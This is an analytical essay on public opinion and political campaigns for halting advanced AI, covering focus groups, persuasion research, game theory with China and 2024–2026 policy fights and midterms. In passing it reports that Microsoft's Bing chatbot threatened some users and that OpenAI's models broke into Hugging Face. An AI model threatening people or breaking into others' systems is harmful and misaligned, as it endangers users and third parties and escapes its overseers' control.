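Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which participants turned a dial to show their reaction as they heard each argument. Participants didn't believe many of the claims in an optimistic script about enormous improvements in health, longevity, food production and the economy. They were also unimpressed by the idea of AI as an endlessly patient tutor for children. But Engagious was trying to improve a script in favour of safety rules, so the AI industry's advertisers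 would probably write a better case against those rules.

People can also believe in the benefits of AI and still hesitate to support its development. In the Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), majorities called the benefits of advanced AI good reasons to develop it, but fewer than one in ten fully supported developing AI that performs as well as human experts.

The argument about China is probably the bigger threat to the campaigns. Some conservative men in the focus groups worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, so the argument may turn people against a national pause while leaving them open to a treaty. These men are too few to generalise from, though, and 6 in 10 Republicans said in a Fox News poll in May that the United States should regulate AI on its own.

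Polls suggest that people still favor caution when a question mentions China once. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority chose stricter rules even if they might cost America its lead. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll in which guardrails were more popular than American technological leadership, but a coalition of artists who feel threatened by AI commissioned it. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the country to lead in AI, so the argument that stricter rules would cost America its lead has a large audience, especially on the right. A single survey question is also much less persuasive than months of advertising.

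### How long the effects last

Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining difference between those who had read a statement and those who hadn't. This doesn't prove the effect had vanished. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had around 750 people, and the margin of error on the difference between two groups was about 5 points, so half of the original 6.7-point effect could have remained undetected. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump had also won an election and the German government had collapsed, which may have overshadowed three paragraphs about AI and automation.

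In research on other subjects, the effects of persuasion have lasted from days to months. Alan Gerber and colleagues randomised about $2 million of advertising for the governor of Texas in 2006. The television advertisements had a strong effect, but it had often disappeared by the end of the week. Newspaper opinion articles had a longer effect in experiments by Alexander Coppock and colleagues (2018), moving readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale for at least a month. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla (2016) sent canvassers to talk with voters in Florida for about ten minutes about prejudice against transgender people, and the effect lasted at least three months.

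People seem to keep an opinion longer when they have read reasons for it or talked it through. This comparison is loose because the experiments covered different subjects. Kalla and Broockman also analyzed 49 field experiments on contact from American election campaigns, and their best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for in general elections was zero. Voters in those elections already had a party and heard from both sides. AI is a newer subject, and many people have no firm opinion on it, so messages probably work better now than they will once the parties have taken clear positions.

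### What events have done

Americans became much more concerned about AI in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the change lasted. Pew regularly asks them whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was still 50% in June 2025. None of the randomised experiments came close to producing a 14-point change that lasted two years.

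The timing shows that something in those eight months changed many minds, but not what, because several possible causes overlapped. Millions of people tried a chatbot, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the two open letters of 2023 put extinction in the headlines. Pew's question also covers every kind of concern about AI, not just extinction.

The rise in awareness that the Existential Risk Observatory measured between December 2022 and April 2023 is just as hard to explain. The Observatory suggests that coverage of ChatGPT may be responsible, but both surveys came after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and the letter calling for a six-month pause appeared shortly before the April survey.

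People who already followed AI changed their minds too. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, looked at forecasts by volunteers on the website Metaculus. Between November 2022 and July 2023, their estimate of the chance that a machine would match humans on a demanding two-hour test by 2040 rose from 60% to 92%. Most of these forecasters had presumably heard the arguments about AI long before, so seeing what AI could do probably influenced them more than another warning.

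The best evidence about what changed people's minds in the summer of 2026 is the difference between the two rounds of focus groups. In July, Engagious told participants that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had all warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, the script described how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. This had what Engagious calls a "sizable persuasive effect", and participants stopped dismissing future dangers as scaremongering. But the groups were small, participants weren't randomly assigned to a script, and Engagious changed several other parts of the script at the same time.

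Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in before. An event can't persuade people who don't know about it, so waiting for events and running a campaign are not entirely separate strategies. The break-in gave campaigners a true story to use, but someone still had to tell most people about it.

The effect of Jacob Coxon's resignation in September is harder to judge, because AI executives called for a slower pace in the same month and the June and September polls asked different questions.

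### What a lasting change of mind might cost

A rough calculation can combine these results. ControlAI's proposed budget includes about $16 million of advertising for roughly two billion views, or 0.8 cents a view. Glimpsing an advertisement takes much less attention than reading an article, so suppose that one view in a hundred leads somebody to watch a whole video. The estimate then depends on how many of those viewers change their minds and how many of those changes last.

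| Step | Hopeful case | Sceptical case | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one view | $0.008 | $0.008 | ControlAI's plan, not actual spending |
| Views that lead to a full viewing | 1% | 1% | Assumption |
| Cost of one full viewing | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.008 / 0.01 |
| Viewers who change their minds | 15% | 6.7% | Hopeful: Existential Risk Observatory, without a control group. Sceptical: Battiston and colleagues, for a message about jobs |
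| Changes that last | 50% | 10% | Hopeful: a figure that Georgiadis takes from earlier research. Sceptical: assumption |
| Cost of one lasting change | About $11 | About $119 | $0.80 / (0.15 × 0.5) and $0.80 / (0.067 × 0.1) |

On these assumptions, $16 million would buy 20 million full viewings. If each viewer were a different person, that would produce between 134,000 and 1.5 million lasting changes of mind. The true range is wider, because the 1% rate of full viewings is a guess. If the rate were 0.1%, every cost would be ten times higher, and if no effect lasted, no amount of money would be enough. People who choose to watch a whole video about superintelligence may also have already agreed with it.

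These new supporters would only have changed their answer to a pollster. Battiston and colleagues observed that about 3 people signed a petition for every 43 who said they would. At that rate, each signature would cost around $150 in the hopeful case and $1,700 in the sceptical one.

### People who think AI can't be stopped

Some people accept the danger and would like a halt, but don't believe anyone could bring one about. Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reports on a poll of 1,787 self-selected readers, of whom 46% wanted to stop AI development now and another 30% wanted to delay it until safeguards existed. But most commenters thought it was already too late, and one was glad to be old enough to miss the catastrophe. Comments on a science website can't show how common this attitude is in the country, but they do show that people can support a halt while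 being fatalistic about it.

Fatalists will tell a pollster they support a halt but do nothing to bring one about. More frightening messages may make this worse. In a review of research on health campaigns, Kim Witte and Mike Allen (2000) concluded that fear changes behaviour most when people also believe they can do something effective about the danger. Frightened people who see no way out tend to stop listening. This is a serious problem for campaigners who describe extinction as nearly certain.

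The plans for inspecting chips and data centres are a partial answer, because they show how a halt might work. But many people also doubt the government's competence. Some liberals in the focus groups expected companies to flout any rules or officials to enforce them badly, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators. A campaign for a treaty with China has to overcome even stronger doubts of this kind.

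### Hiding an unpopular opinion

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misstating what one wants because of social pressure. Each person who stays quiet makes the opinion look rarer, which gives others more reason to stay quiet too. An opinion that most people hold can therefore seem eccentric for years, until a few people admit to it and many others quickly follow.

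People may plausibly keep a fear of AI to themselves, since mentioning it risks making them sound as though they have watched too many films. Denise might tell an anonymous survey that AI could kill everyone and say nothing about it at work. The August focus-group script included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants began naming films themselves. Perhaps the admission made the subject less embarrassing, though participants had also just heard about Hugging Face.

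People can badly misjudge each other's views. Gregg Sparkman and colleagues (2022) found that Americans estimated national support for major climate policies at 37% to 43%, when it was actually 66% to 80%. If the same is true of AI, publishing polls might be one of the cheapest things a campaign can do.

Many people may also not mention extinction at work because they are thinking about something else. Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll listed AI among their top two issues. Pollsters could help separate the two explanations by asking people what they think of a pause and then what they expect their neighbours to think.

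### Whether publicity backfires

People who warn that superintelligence could overpower every government are also saying that it would be extremely powerful, and some listeners will want to own it. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, by getting many people interested in it and helping DeepMind raise money when few investors took the idea seriously. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but fear of AI was one reason Musk helped found OpenAI.

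This objection was stronger when few investors had heard of AGI. By 2026 the companies were advertising it themselves, so few investors would have first learned about it from a protest march. Governments that haven't yet thought of superintelligence as a weapon are a more serious concern, and campaigners can't control which governments hear their message.

The other worry is that public concern will fade if nothing terrible happens soon. In 2023, some people who worked on AI risk feared that the warnings had succeeded too early. If the public expected a catastrophe within a few years and got useful assistants instead, those who gave the warnings would look foolish, perhaps just as the danger became acute. Others replied that AI would keep doing astonishing things, so nobody would think the concern had been silly. The Hugging Face break-in supports their view so far. But ten years of helpful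 and mostly harmless AI could reassure people more than occasional accidents alarm them.

Campaigners can reduce this risk by admitting that they don't know when the danger will arrive. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* also argues for modesty, because a listener who hears a 99% chance of doom will decide that the speaker is crazy before hearing the assumptions behind the estimate.

Honesty about dates won't entirely solve the problem, because a successful halt would recreate it. If governments stopped developers from building superintelligence and nobody died, some voters would conclude that the halt had worked, and others that there had never been any danger.

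## How public opinion becomes policy, and why majorities often lose

Even a permanent change in public opinion would not halt AI development until governments acted on it. PauseAI gives the example of an imaginary member of the European Parliament (MEP) who gets an excellent briefing on superintelligence, more or less believes it and then does nothing. To act, she would have to oppose a rich industry whose money her government wants to attract, and do so before most of her colleagues were ready. Her constituents write to her about other things. PauseAI thinks a better briefing would make no difference, but six months of letters from voters who will remember the issue at the next election might.

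Her real counterpart is Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian MEP. At a conference that PauseAI held at the European Parliament in February 2026, Bricmont told the group that she agreed with it but needed more public support. She may have meant it, but politicians also say this to put off a difficult request politely, so her remark is weak evidence of what she would do if the letters arrived. PauseAI also says that the conference led another MEP, Brando Benifei, to suggest restricting AI development beyond certain levels of capability. Benifei, who had helped steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament, evidently didn't need a mass movement before suggesting this, though a suggestion commits a politician to much less than a vote does.

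Public support is only one of the five conditions that PauseAI sets for an international pause:

1. a public mandate so visible that leaders gain politically by signing a treaty
2. enough agreement among experts and other elites that pausing is the responsible choice
3. enough political will in several major powers to make refusing to cooperate unattractive
4. a technical and legal framework that governments could put into effect at once
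5. the ability to turn a sudden event into political action before attention fades.

It expects its own work to help with the first, third and fifth, and leaves the others mostly to scientists and policy organisations.

### Permission or pressure

Campaigners also disagree about what public support does to a politician. In an online discussion in 2026, someone who had just visited congressional offices in Washington argued that most politicians don't want to gamble with human extinction either, but are afraid to be the first to say so. On this view, once the public is aware of the danger, politicians feel allowed to speak, discover that their colleagues share their fears, and act. Voters only have to encourage politicians who are already inclined to agree with them.

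Others in the discussion thought the incentives to build AI were too strong for public disapproval to matter. One pointed out that most people hate going to work on Monday morning and could all refuse, yet they still go. Another suspected that leaders see AI as their last chance to stay in power. On this view, leaders expect to lose to China or to populists at home unless they gamble on AI, which might let them win for good.

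How much persuasion is needed depends heavily on which side is right. If politicians are already frightened of AI, a campaign only has to show them that voters won't punish them for acting, and existing polls come close to showing that. If politicians want what AI could give them, voters have to threaten something those politicians want more.

Some evidence supports the idea that politicians need permission. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson describe an experiment in New Mexico. They asked more than 10,000 residents about a proposed tax rebate, then sent letters with the local results to a randomly chosen half of the state's House of Representatives. Legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. But no large industry stood to lose its business over the rebate. The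 experiment shows that information can be enough when there is little opposition, and a halt to advanced AI development would be a much harder case.

### How often majorities get their way

The best-known research on this subject reached pessimistic conclusions. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular policy change. They estimated support among people with middle incomes and among the affluent (those richer than 90% of the population), and recorded which interest groups were for or against. Then they checked whether each change happened within four years.

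Gilens and Page first related policy to each group's preferences separately, then to all three groups' preferences together. A coefficient near zero means a group's support made almost no difference to the outcome.

| Whose preferences | Coefficient, separately | Coefficient, all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

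Average citizens seemed to have influence over policy only because they usually wanted the same things as the affluent. When Gilens and Page controlled for what the affluent wanted, that apparent influence almost disappeared. Many journalists concluded that the United States was an oligarchy.

That conclusion was too strong. Bashir (2015) points out that the preferences of average citizens and elites are so similar that their effects are hard to separate with this method. He simulated data in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the elites. In over 20% of his trials, Gilens and Page's method still produced an estimate of roughly zero for average citizens. He also found that average citizens got their way on 47% of the 185 questions on which the two groups took opposite sides.

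*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, found that rich and middle-income people agree about 90% of the time, and that when they disagree, the rich win 53% of the time, according to a summary by the Institute for Free Speech, an American group that opposes limits on political spending. *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, by Enns, shows that even where the two groups differ in how much they support a policy, the result is about what it would be if politicians listened only to middle-income people, because the policies they like most are usually also the ones the rich like most.

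So a campaign for a halt needn't assume that politicians ignore ordinary people. It is more discouraging that both middle-income and affluent Americans often fail to get the policy changes they want. Only 588 of the 1,779 proposed changes happened, about a third. When at least 80% of middle-income Americans wanted a change, it happened only 47% of the time. With the same level of support among the affluent, it happened 52% of the time. Both rates are roughly double the 23% for changes that neither group favoured.

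This bias works against a halt. Companies can currently train more powerful models without permission, so a halt would require a new law or treaty, while its opponents would only have to prevent one. Support for a pause in the September polls was also well below 80%, and many campaigners don't think they have four years.

American states have a similar record. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public support for 39 policies in each of the 50 states. State policy matched the majority's wishes only about half of the time. Matsusaka (2025) found that individual legislators did somewhat better, voting with majority opinion 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. A popular bill can also fail in committee, in the other chamber or through a governor's veto, which may partly explain why policies match public opinion less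 often than votes do.

Lax and Phillips also found that states were more likely to adopt a policy as support for it rose. This is compatible with majorities losing half the time, because the chance of adoption doesn't jump when support passes 50%. A policy with 60% support has a better chance than one with 45%, but it may still fail. This research suggests that the chance rises gradually, without the threshold that campaigners often hope for when they ask how many people they need.

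### When the public is watching

Lax and Phillips found that policy was more likely to match majority opinion when an issue was salient. *Democratic Deficit on Salient Issues* extends their work with newer data on seven prominent questions about health care and immigration. Majorities still often lost, but states were more likely to change policy to match opinion when the majority was large.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper explains why industries benefit when few people are watching. He studied corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Most voters had never thought about these rules, so politicians gained little by learning the details and relied on the managers who already knew them. Managers usually got the rules they wanted. They had much less success with executive pay once it angered the public, because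 politicians could then win votes by opposing them.

Training thresholds and chip inspections are as dull and technical as corporate takeover rules, and AI companies know far more about them than legislators do. The risk of extinction is not dull, but very few voters rank AI among their most important issues. A campaign that led more voters to treat AI as a priority could take away much of the companies' advantage, even if it didn't change anybody's opinion of a pause.

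Keeping an issue salient is harder. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, demands a solution, realises what it would require and gradually loses interest. Government action can also speed up that loss of interest. In 1995, Christopher Wlezien, one of the researchers who replied to Gilens and Page, compared the public to a thermostat because people who ask for more of a policy tend to want less of it once they get some. If Congress passed mandatory safety standards, many voters would probably feel that enough had been done and turn their attention elsewhere.

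### Why a few companies can defeat millions of people

Even when the public does care, it may not act. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake, even if the large group has more to lose in total.

Suppose a proposed safety rule would cost five AI companies $2 billion each, or $10 billion in total. It would be worth $100 to each of 260 million American adults, or $26 billion in total, so the country would gain from it. But if lobbying could raise the chance of defeating the rule by ten percentage points, that would be worth $200 million to each company, so each would have good reason to pay for lobbyists.

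If the rule passes, Denise will gain $100 whether or not she wrote to her senator. A letter with a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the matter is worth a hundredth of a cent to her. If every adult gave a dollar, together they could outspend any one of the companies, but each would do slightly better by letting the others pay.

This argument holds even when people's lives are at stake. Suppose Denise values her own life at $10 million and thinks a halt would reduce her chance of dying by five percentage points. The halt is then worth $500,000 to her. A letter that takes her an hour to write and has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the halt is therefore worth 50 cents to her.

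The answer changes if she cares about other people, even slightly. If she values the life of each of the other 340 million Americans at a ten-thousandth of her own, her letter is worth about 34,000 times as much, or $17,000. These numbers are made up, but the reasoning casts doubt on PauseAI's expectation that its movement will grow faster as people realise that a pause would protect them personally. PauseAI's reason is that movements of people defending their own interests have usually outgrown those acting on behalf of others. That may be historically true, but by Olson's argument selfish people still have a reason to stay at home and let others march, while people who feel responsible for strangers do not.

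Olson's problem doesn't always decide the outcome. The political scientist James Q. Wilson observed that a determined individual can sometimes mobilise the public against a concentrated industry, as Ralph Nader did over car safety. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise to him at a Senate hearing. Congress passed federal safety standards later that year with almost no opposition. But carmakers could add seat belts and go on selling cars. A company that exists to build the most powerful AI systems could not comply with a halt so easily, and would presumably fight it much harder.

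### When each government expects the other to continue

A government that overcame opposition from its own industry would still have to consider its rivals. The table below gives invented scores for four possible outcomes, as American and Chinese leaders might see them. The American score comes first, and higher is better.

| | China halts | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| **US halts** | 3, 3 | −2, 4 |
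| **US continues** | 4, −2 | 1, 1 |

The United States and China would both prefer a joint halt (a payoff of 3 each) to a race (1 each). But the United States does better by continuing whether China halts (4 instead of 3) or continues (1 instead of −2). China's leaders face the same choice, so both countries continue.

If the public punishes leaders who continue AI development, those leaders' score for continuing falls by the size of the punishment. The result then depends on how severe the punishment is in each country.

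| Punishment in the US | Punishment in China | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Both continue |
| 2 | 0 | Both continue |
| 4 | 0 | The US halts and China continues |
| 2 | 2 | Both halt if each trusts the other to halt; otherwise both continue |
| 4 | 2 | Both halt |

In the second row, American campaigners have built a strong movement, but the outcome is the same. Their president would now halt if China did, because continuing would then score only 4 − 2 = 2. But China has no reason to halt, and she still does better by continuing (1 − 2 = −1) than by halting alone (−2). A movement twice as strong would make her halt even if China didn't, and China would still continue.

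In the fourth row, each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Inspections could break the deadlock by giving each side grounds to trust the other. PauseAI argues that nobody tries to stop the race partly because people believe nobody can. That is correct in this row but not in the first three, where China would continue even if it were certain that the United States had stopped.

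Trade sanctions could punish China's leaders even if the Chinese public didn't. A treaty could threaten sanctions against any country that kept developing advanced AI. If these took 2 points from China's leaders, they would have the same effect as an angry public, provided someone was willing to impose them.

Persuading leaders would also change the scores. The first table treats superintelligence as a prize for whoever builds it. Suppose leaders instead believe that it has a 10% chance of causing a disaster worth −10 to both countries, whether one continues or both do. The expected score for continuing alone falls to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−10) = 2.6, which is less than the 3 from a joint halt. Fairly moderate fear is then enough to make leaders prefer a joint halt to winning the race, without any pressure from voters. But they would still need to trust each other to halt, because a leader who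 expects her rival to continue faces the same risk of disaster whatever she does, and so may as well compete for the prize.

### Stigma instead of law

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has proposed a route that avoids most of these obstacles because it doesn't begin with governments. In a 2023 essay, he argued that the public could slow AI down by treating work on it as evil. He expected lost jobs, disturbing sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to provoke a moral backlash. If the backlash became intense enough, he argued, friends, relatives and potential partners would shun AI researchers.

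Miller thinks researchers would be unusually sensitive to stigma because they are used to admiration and could find well-paid work in computer games or cybersecurity. Investors would then avoid AI companies to protect their reputations, and so would suppliers, from chipmakers and cloud services to law firms and caterers. Laws could follow, and would be easier to enforce because colleagues and neighbours would report anyone who broke them. Miller later argued that stigma could also work quickly, whereas relying on politicians would mean waiting for elections and treaties.

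He is right that researchers care what others think of them, and stigma could start with far fewer people than a law requires. A researcher's spouse and closest friends may influence her more than a million strangers do. But this also limits what stigma can do, because many AI developers, as one critic pointed out, live among other AI developers and technology enthusiasts, and people outside those circles have no friendship to withdraw.

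This critic preferred boycotts, since many more people use the big technology companies' products than know anyone who works on AGI. Miller replied that hundreds of millions of people would not suddenly give up Gmail or Windows. The critic answered that if most of the world believed AI would cause extinction, as Miller's scenario assumed, people would find or build alternatives. Both plans become easy if nearly everyone believes in the danger, but neither includes a way to persuade them.

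Another participant supported shaming those who are building superintelligence but worried that an angry public might not distinguish them from engineers who work on self-driving cars, or even from people trying to stop dangerous AI. Miller agreed that the distinction mattered and wished there were better words for it. He rejects violence, but he has acknowledged that once people see AI developers as traitors to humanity, the main challenge will be to keep the backlash peaceful.

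Stigma could also drive out the wrong people. Researchers who worry about the dangers and care about public opinion would probably leave first, and companies could replace them with people who care about neither. Miller's own examples suggest that an industry can survive a bad reputation. Many investors already avoid weapons, alcohol, tobacco, pornography and gambling, as he notes, but companies in all five industries still find investors, staff and customers.

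Stigma also does not remove the international problem. If it drove researchers out of American companies while researchers in China remained national heroes, the result would be the one in the third row of the table, even without a law.

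## What public pressure has done to AI policy so far

Political scientists have found that majorities often lose policy fights, especially when they want a change, few of them care much about it, and an organised industry opposes it. All three conditions applied in 2024, when California tried to regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). By late 2026 more voters cared, so the later cases are a better test of what public pressure can achieve.

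### California's SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to publish a safety plan, pay for an outside audit every year and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued a company whose model caused mass deaths or $500 million of damage. The bill set no limit on how powerful a model could be.

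Most polls showed support for the bill. In one for the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, 77% of Californians supported requiring companies to test their models for risks. But the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned a poll in which 46% were against it and 28% in favour. The Chamber's question mentioned fines for small startups and jobs leaving the state. That was unfair, since the bill exempted nearly all startups, but opponents make such claims in real campaigns too. The gap between the polls suggests that few Californians had a firm opinion.

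OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. The legislature passed it comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that the bill overlooked smaller models used in risky ways and could give the public a false sense of security. He was in his last term, so voters couldn't remove him over the veto, and probably few would have wanted to.

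Some activists argued that if companies fight a mild bill this hard, moderation gains nothing and campaigners may as well ask for a pause. Events over the next two years don't quite support this view. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that makes the largest developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. A year later, the Los Angeles Times reported, he signed an order to speed up a law calling for independent oversight of AI companies. Fakti's *Democrats prepare an artificial intelligence plan* adds that an expert commission he convened is proposing standards for safety tests.

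Californians had told pollsters all along that they wanted safety rules. By 2026, however, Newsom was a possible presidential candidate, and rivals such as Governor Wes Moore of Maryland were publishing their own AI plans.

### The Senate vote on state AI laws

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's budget bill, and the Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money. Many AI companies and investors wanted one national standard instead of fifty state ones. The ban would have left them with almost no rules, because Congress hadn't passed any. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, found that voters opposed the ban by about three to one.

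Most voters had probably never heard of the proposed federal ban on state AI regulation. The pressure to remove it came from people who already had influence, including forty state attorneys general, seventeen Republican governors, child safety groups and musicians afraid of AI imitations. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the agreement, since even Ted Cruz, the Texas senator who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost.

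The ban was easier to defeat because this time the industry needed Congress to act. The victory is also incomplete, since Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and AP reported a year later that lawmakers still hadn't agreed whether federal restrictions should override state ones.

### The bill to pause AI and ban superintelligence

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced their proposal on 3 September 2026 and published the full bill on 23 September. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and had written safety rules. After that, companies would need a federal charter to build advanced AI and federal approval to release it, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The bill would also ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop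 better AI systems.

Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a copy of the sponsors' press release, says individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", meaning the government would dissolve them. Casar also assured voters that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT."

In the Data for Progress poll, 68% of likely voters backed the proposal, but few Americans ranked AI among their top issues. The bill also faced a Republican Congress and a president who opposed restrictions. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) reports that Sanders plans several AI bills for the new year and still wants the ban. In early December he told the Senate that AI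 development should be treated as a national emergency.

The bill may have had some influence without passing. Connor Leahy, who runs ControlAI, says that interest in Congress in banning recursive self-improvement has risen sharply. He has a reason to say this because he campaigns for such a ban, but there is some independent support for his claim. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting her FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require independent audits of AI companies. The new version would make companies disclose recursive self-improvement and submit it to audits, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This is milder than the proposal from Sanders and Casar, which would make the same work punishable by prison. Trahan may also have acted for other reasons, since AI companies had been publishing figures on how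 much of their research AI was doing.

### The White House accord

On 22 September Trump told the United Nations that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. A week later he signed the voluntary accord on safety audits with six chief executives. The accord left open the possibility of later regulation, though Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

The timing suggests Trump felt some pressure. The accord came soon after the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation, and five weeks before an election. But voters may not have been the main source of that pressure. Three of the signatories, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, had been asking for more government oversight.

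Whatever his motive, the public got less than it wanted. Most voters in an October Reuters poll thought the administration and Congress weren't taking AI's risks seriously enough, and wanted new regulations, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Under the accord, the companies can still train whatever they like.

### How much AI mattered in the midterms

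On 3 November Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Many reports, including Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, gave the total of 56%, which makes AI sound like one of the main issues of the election.

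The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation, disagrees. It points out that AI came last in several of NBC's exit polls, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption. In an October New York Times/Siena poll, less than 1% of voters named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote. Gallup found that voters ranked them tenth out of eleven issues, ahead of only climate change.

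Voters in the exit poll could call as many issues crucial as they liked, whereas the New York Times made them choose one. If Denise, the Ohio bookkeeper, were angry about her electricity bill and blamed the data centre down the road, she could truthfully tell NBC that data centres were a major factor in her vote and tell the New York Times that her top issue was the cost of living. Neither answer would show what she thought about superintelligence, because NBC asked about AI and data centres together.

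Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) makes a similar point against the sceptics. In an October NBC poll, only 3% of voters called AI data centres the country's most important issue, but practically nobody would have in 2024. Anger about the cost of living is also partly anger about electricity prices. Reason is a libertarian magazine that supports data centres, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate the backlash.

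Reason also reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, which complicates its argument. Perhaps their Republican opponents had turned against data centres too, so voters saw no difference between the candidates on the issue. Campaigns in difficult races may also have been more willing to try a new issue.

*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults that found a link between opposition to local data centres and voting intentions. Among those who opposed a local data centre, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat for the House and 25% for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But voters' choice of candidate may have shaped their views on data centres, since people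 often adopt the opinions of a candidate they have already chosen.

CBS News (2026) attributes the midterm result mainly to the economy and Trump's unpopularity. That is the more plausible explanation for such a large swing, although AI may have mattered in particular states. In Ohio, which Trump had carried three times, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won a Senate seat by about five points. But a professor who polls Ohioans on data centres warned against attributing the result directly to that issue, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

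### What the industry's money bought

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Its donors included OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Public First, with significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

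Leading the Future hoped to copy the cryptocurrency industry, which had frightened politicians in 2024 by spending heavily against its critics. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. The network spent more than $8 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent even more supporting him. Bores lost by about four points.

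Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, also campaigned on AI safety and had the party establishment's support, so it is unclear whether the industry's money decided the race. HR NEWS (2026) reports that many observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by letting him run as the industry's enemy. Afterwards the two networks mostly avoided close contests, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

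The largest exception was South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. They included candidates supported by the side that wants more regulation, so the national swing to the Democrats probably explains most of these defeats.

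The results should still make politicians less afraid of the industry's money. But neither network was campaigning for a halt, so the election didn't show how much AI companies would spend to defeat one. Presumably they would spend far more than $79 million.

### The votes against data centres

WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) updates the early count of local ballot measures to 47. Of these, 44 had gone against data centres, one had gone in favour, and two were still undecided. The one in favour was in Harwood, a North Dakota town of under a thousand people, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before large projects.

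Ohio had 21 of the measures. Eleven were bans, which passed with an average of about 73% of the vote, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. Some measures elsewhere were much milder, such as a 180-day moratorium in Maine. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes a stricter measure in Kansas, a ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The ban lasts ten years unless voters reverse it.

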